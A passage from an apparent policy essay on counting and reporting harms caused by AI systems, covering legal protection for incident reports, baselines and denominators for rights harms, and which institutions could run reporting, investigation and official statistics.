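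The law probably needs to require exposure figures and record linkage, with penalties for refusing. But fear of lawsuits is an obstacle to reporting. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Giving AI companies blanket protection would be unfair to bereaved families who need evidence. A better compromise would protect the reports that companies write for safety purposes but let courts obtain the original chat logs.

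If a company still refuses to share its data, researchers can estimate exposure from surveys and harm from coroners' files or insurance claims. These sources are cruder, but they don't come from the company under suspicion.

### Rights without a baseline

In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a Baltimore-area high school mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* classes this as a loss of rights and freedoms. Estimating how many students police would have handcuffed without the detector wouldn't settle whether this student's treatment was acceptable.

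For such cases, an account can report how often a stated rule was broken, for example how many times per thousand alarms police detained someone on an alarm that no person had checked. These breaches should have their own total, because adding a wrongful detention to a death gives a number with no clear meaning.

Other harms to rights do have a baseline. Suppose a bank's staff would wrongly reject 40 of 1,000 sound loan applicants. An AI system wrongly rejects 30, of whom the staff would have accepted 20. The AI has caused 20 wrongful rejections and prevented 30, so net harm is −10. The bank can reasonably prefer the AI, but if the AI discriminated against those 20 people, they still have a valid complaint even though 30 others were treated better. For rights, gross harm (the 20 rejections the AI caused) is therefore more important than net harm.

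The denominator may also need to change. At a school in Almendralejo in Spain, students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into nude images. The girls had never used the app, so victims per thousand pupils would be a better measure than a rate per user. The harm can be defined without mentioning AI, as a sexual image of a child made without consent, and investigators could record separately whether someone had used AI, a conventional photo editor or a camera.

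### Who could run each part

No single body is well placed to do all this. Wei and Heim observe that regulators may avoid inviting reports that could make them look bad, while agencies without regulatory power win trust more easily but can't hold anyone to account. The assignments below are part of the proposal, and the precedents show that each kind of work is feasible.

| Part | Possible operator | Precedent |
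|---|---|---|
| Public alerts | The AIID and the OECD's AIM | Both already collect cases |
| Confidential reports from employees | A public body with no power to punish | NASA's aviation scheme |
| Investigations of single cases | An independent board with access to logs | The US National Transportation Safety Board |
| Mandatory reports and exposure figures | A regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | The US order on crashes of automated cars |
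| Blind coding of causes | A public health institute | India's Million Death Study |
| Baselines and official totals | A national statistics office | ONS's estimates of excess deaths |

A statistics office is well placed to count AI harms because it doesn't sell AI, sue AI companies or license them. It would need a health agency to link users' records to deaths, and outside statisticians to check its plans.

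Companies should have to pass on serious complaints about their chatbots, because most complaints will probably reach them first. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. Automatic monitoring can't replace reports from the public. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

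Families and users should also have a single place to report harms. US cybersecurity reporting is an example to avoid, with at least 45 requirements spread across 22 federal agencies. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a better model because it accepts reports of everything from railway accidents to pollution and sends each one to the right agency.

Some of the work can start without new laws or any company's cooperation. Database editors could record what happened separately from what caused it in new entries, and researchers could code a sample of existing cases blind. Any team planning to estimate next year's excess harm could publish its baselines now.
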